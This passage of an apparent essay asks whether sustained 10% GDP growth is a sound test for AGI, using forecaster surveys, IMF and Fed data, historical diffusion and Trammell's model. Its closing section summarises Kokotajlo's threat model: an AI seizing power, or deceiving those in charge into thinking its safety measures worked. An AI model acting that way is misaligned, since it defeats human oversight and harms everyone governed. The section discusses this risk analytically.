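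They asked how fast American GDP would grow on average in 2025–29 and in 2045–49. Participants answered once with everything taken into account, and again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts of annual real growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
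| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario comes close to most descriptions of AGI. By 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, matches them on cost and reliability, and can control robots in any home or factory. The median economist still expects growth of 3.5% a year two decades later. If that is right, AGI could exist for twenty years without growth coming near Nadella's threshold.

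The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. They attributed their modest growth forecasts mostly to slow adoption, noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has. That precedent is weaker than it sounds because none of those economies could add workers by manufacturing them.

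If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist also expects total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year in 2045–49, less than half the 6% in the growth-accounting calculation.

The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. The median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 7.0% in 2045–49 after rapid progress, and the median AI expert saw the same chance that it would exceed 9.3%. When Karger and colleagues combined the AI experts' forecasts, they found about a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. They also found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. But the sample was small, as only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey.

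A newer poll covers more countries but gives less detail about the size of the gains. In October 2026 the Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, as 冷眸 (2026) reported in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*. In the survey, 54% of the economists expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. An extra half a percentage point of annual growth could count as significant and would still leave growth far below 10%.

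A few people are betting on much faster growth. *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a wager on whether American real GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which means a bet on the rise breaks even on average if its chance is one in five.

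## When growth figures mislead about AI

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and the advanced economies by 2.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Advanced economies grew by 2.0% in 2025, and the fund forecasts 1.9% for 2027. Their total growth over the three years would be 6.1%, while the three-year version of the test requires 33.1%.

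Over the past year, AI improved far faster than the economy grew. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

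The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, reports that this length was doubling every several months as of mid-2026.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six of these models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. So AI may still fall short of AGI in capability as well as in its effect on growth.

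Growth below 10% a year can't establish that AGI hasn't arrived, because growth could easily stay that low after it did. The AI experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed saw only about a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth in 2045–49, even if AI progressed rapidly. On those odds, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI existed, and then learned that the economy had failed the test, should lower that probability to about 47%.

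### The lag between invention and growth

Electricity took decades to change how factories worked. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David notes that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, about twenty years after Edison's light bulb. They reached half roughly twenty years later.

At first many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, and builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Owners whose old buildings were still serviceable had little reason to make the change quickly.

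Nadella made a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution in November 2025, in Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. "After 70 years of diffusion is when you started seeing the economic growth," he said. He argued that even if AI spreads quickly, growth won't come until people change "the work, the work artifact, and the workflow". He thought a process that took 70 years, or perhaps 150, might now take 20 or 25.

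If the wait began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, growth would arrive between 2042 and 2047. The economy could therefore fail Nadella's test for another fifteen or twenty years even if firms adopt AI as fast as he expects. He also hoped to compress 200 years of the Industrial Revolution into 20. That implies annual growth above 10%, because Britain averaged more than 1% a year over those two centuries, and ten years of 1% growth packed into one year is 10.5%. But this growth would happen during the twenty years, which doesn't quite fit his other remark that it would come after them.

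AI is still early in this process. A quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These figures count businesses that use AI at all, even if they use it very little. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that only 16% of American employees use AI at work every day.

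To look for an effect on productivity, Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Output per hour is growing faster in the most exposed industries, such as information and finance. But the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady over time, so the gains that experiments find on individual tasks do not yet show up in productivity across industries. One reason they give is that speeding up one task helps a firm little if the delay is elsewhere, which is the weak-link problem that Jones and Tonetti describe.

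Growth figures may also omit some gains. If a household replaces a $200 accountant with a $20 AI service that prepares the same tax return, its spending falls by $180. Unless statisticians recognise this as a price cut, they will record lower output. Soto and colleagues warn of this problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

However, mismeasurement alone could hardly hide growth of 10%. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so if it grew by 10% and official figures showed 2%, they would miss about $2.4 trillion of output in the first year, or more than $18,000 per household.

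The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because factory owners had to rebuild to use electric motors well, while firms already know how to take on a new colleague. In the November interview, Dwarkesh Patel described models that might become a coworker able to use any software and move between platforms. Such a system would require much less reorganisation than today's assistants do. If firms are adopting AI slowly because it can't yet do a whole job, the slow adoption is partly evidence of AI's limited capability, and Nadella's test is a better one than the history of electricity suggests.

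### Ability that nobody is allowed to use

Even a perfect digital coworker might not be allowed to work in much of the economy. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the argument that governments will keep AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine, which together account for roughly a third of American consumer spending. If the argument is right, very strong AI tools could exist without "making everybody rich". The post also raises the question of which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not.

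Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind had this kind of obstacle in mind when they wrote *Levels of AGI* (2023). They propose ranking systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A "competent" AGI, for example, would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. One of their principles is that a system qualifies if it can demonstrably do the tasks, even if no one has put it to work.

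"Levels of AGI" rejects deployment as a condition for AGI because the definition would then depend on factors outside the technology, such as law, social acceptance and safety concerns. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can do a doctor's cognitive work, but regulators refuse to license it. Under Nadella's test, a change in the licensing law could turn the same system into AGI.

Morris and colleagues want tests to use tasks that people value in real life, including economically valuable ones. The Remote Labor Index comes close, since it tests AI agents on jobs that clients paid for, whether or not firms have adopted the agents.

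A defender of Nadella can reply that he wanted to know whether AI was making people better off and repaying the money spent on it, and that a system regulators keep out of hospitals does neither, whatever its abilities. This is a good defence of what he said to Patel in February 2025, but not of the Madrona version, in which growth determines whether AGI has arrived.

### How full automation can end in slow growth

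The economist Philip Trammell has constructed an example in which AI has automated everything and no law restricts it, yet GDP still ends up growing more slowly than before automation. The result depends on how statisticians calculate real growth. They average the growth in the quantity of each good, weighting each good by its share of spending.

Trammell's imaginary economy has two goods and a fixed population. Everyone's wellbeing, or utility, is

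U = ln(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two goods that a person consumes. An extra unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, so people value it less the more they have. An extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1.

At first only good 1 exists, and output grows by 2% a year until each person has one unit. Then an invention automates all production and makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same to produce, and productivity in both grows by 30% a year for 14 years. People keep buying one unit of good 1 and spend all their additional income on good 2, because a second unit of good 1 would be worth less to them than the same spending on good 2.

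After 14 years of 30% growth, compounded continuously, the economy can produce e^4.2, or about 67, times as much. Each person now has one unit of good 1 and 66 of good 2, so good 1 accounts for 1/67 of spending.

From then on, productivity in good 1 grows by 100% a year while productivity in good 2 stands still. Each year the price of good 1 halves and people buy twice as much of it, which leaves its share of spending unchanged. GDP growth is therefore

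(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5%

This is lower than the 2% before automation, even though the economy is doubling its output of good 1 every year. If good 2 had never existed, GDP would have grown by 30% a year for 14 years and by 100% a year afterwards. Yet good 2 made people much better off. In year 14 their utility is 66, compared with 4.2 if they could have bought only good 1.

The example is a weaker objection to Nadella's test than it first appears, because growth falls to 1.5% only after 14 years at 30%. The economy would therefore pass the three-year test as soon as anyone could apply it. Trammell suggests an extension that would be a bigger problem for the test, in which people keep inventing goods that are slow to improve at first, so that GDP never grows quickly even though the output of every good eventually does.

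He doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above the 10% or so a year that the fastest East Asian economies sustained while catching up. His example is meant to show that theory alone can't guarantee such growth, since GDP has no necessary connection to what an economy is technically able to do.

One reader replied that this is essentially the Baumol effect, in which goods whose productivity improves slowly hold back growth. They reworked the example so that both goods were available from the start and productivity in good 2 always rose more slowly. GDP growth still fell once people began to buy good 2, because their appetite for more of good 1 had declined, not because of automation or the new good. The reader concluded that the past is a reasonable guide to the future, and expected AGI to bring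 rapid growth unless human wants turn out to be very peculiar.

Trammell had anticipated the comparison. He sees the Baumol effect as a reason to expect slow growth if automation is almost complete, but in his example automation is fully complete. The reader seems right about the mechanism. The distinction matters little to someone watching GDP, because the figure would be just as low in both cases.

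### Growth without AGI

A high growth figure can also mislead. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year, and the actual rise was about 1.1%. These rates vary widely from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth.

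Heavy spending by technology companies doesn't show that AI caused the latest jump in growth, because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American firm buys a server made in Taiwan, statisticians add the price to investment and subtract it again as an import, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is harder to import.

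Estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ widely, mainly because of how they treat imports. Harvard economist Jason Furman suggested that technology and software investment accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Goldman Sachs's chief economist put AI's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*. Analyst Joseph Politano, whom Tom's Hardware also cites, calculated that AI contributed about 0.2 of the 2.2 percentage points of growth.

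The best estimate for 2026 is that AI investment accounts for about a third of US growth. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley counts investment in computers, software and data centres and subtracts net imports of computers and chips. The result is 36% of growth over the year to the second quarter, or 44% without subtracting imports. He lowers the 36% to about a third because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

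The Federal Reserve economists' figures for the start of the year agree closely. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate that AI spending added 0.73 points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports. They estimated that it added only 0.14 points in the last quarter of 2025, but even that small amount was most of the quarter's growth because the economy barely grew.

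A third of growth is less than one percentage point, and it comes from building the equipment rather than from using it. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not the centre later has customers. If companies spent the same amount on data centres every year, the building would add nothing to growth after the first year, because growth depends on the increase in spending.

Construction alone is unlikely to make an economy pass Nadella's test without AGI. To lift growth from 2% to 10%, AI investment net of imports would have to rise each year by an amount equal to about 8% of GDP, reaching roughly a quarter of the economy within three years.

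Optimism about AI can also raise growth. Knightley estimates that American households have gained $33 trillion in financial assets since ChatGPT's release and spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. That works out to about $144 billion a year in extra spending over three and a half years, or 0.44% of GDP. Not all of those gains are due to AI, and a fall in share prices could reverse part of the effect no matter how good the models are.

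Some Persian Gulf economies may soon grow by close to 10% for reasons that have little to do with AI. The war in the Middle East has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10% this year, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). An economy that shrinks by 15% has to grow by almost 18% to return to its previous size.

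The IMF assumes that the strait will reopen in March 2027, and forecasts growth of 6.3% that year for the Middle East and Central Asia. It expects world growth to rise to 3.4%, but a modest rise like this could mostly reflect the return of oil shipments. ABC News reports that India should grow by 7% this year, but India is still catching up with richer countries. The three-year test excludes both rebounds and catch-up growth.

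### Danger before growth

Kokotajlo objects to watching GDP for a different reason. He cares most about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he argues there is a good chance it will come years before world growth speeds up. It could be the day an AI system seizes power, but he thinks it would more likely come earlier and gradually.

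He argues that to speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to do many jobs more cheaply than people can, so firms need a great many inexpensive copies. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but it might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Growth also takes time, because companies have to design products, test them and build factories. A political or military takeover can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

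Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system with harmful aims might not need to take over a government if it could persuade those in charge that its safety measures had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid. People could also pass the point of no return using AI that has no aims of its own. A company or government that dismissed the risks might use its latest systems to win the argument, or rival powers might keep their best AI secret, so it never reached the wider economy.

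He cites European colonial expansion as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. But world output was still on roughly the same path as in antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Anyone in 1700 who waited for growth to accelerate before worrying about European conquest would have waited far too long.

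Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison. The conquests also differ from AI in an important way, since they took place over two centuries when growth was slow everywhere, whereas companies are already selling AI to anyone who will pay. He accepts that growth could speed up first. He claims only that the abilities needed to transform an economy may differ from those needed to take control of it, and that nobody knows which will come first.

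That uncertainty is enough to make growth a poor early warning. In one of his scenarios, world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without pausing at 30%, because firms are still installing older inventions when far more powerful ones arrive. If growth rose only to 10%, confirming it under the test would take three years. That delay is acceptable for judging whether AI has made people richer, which was Nadella's question, but a government that waited for the result before preparing for dangerous AI could be years too late.
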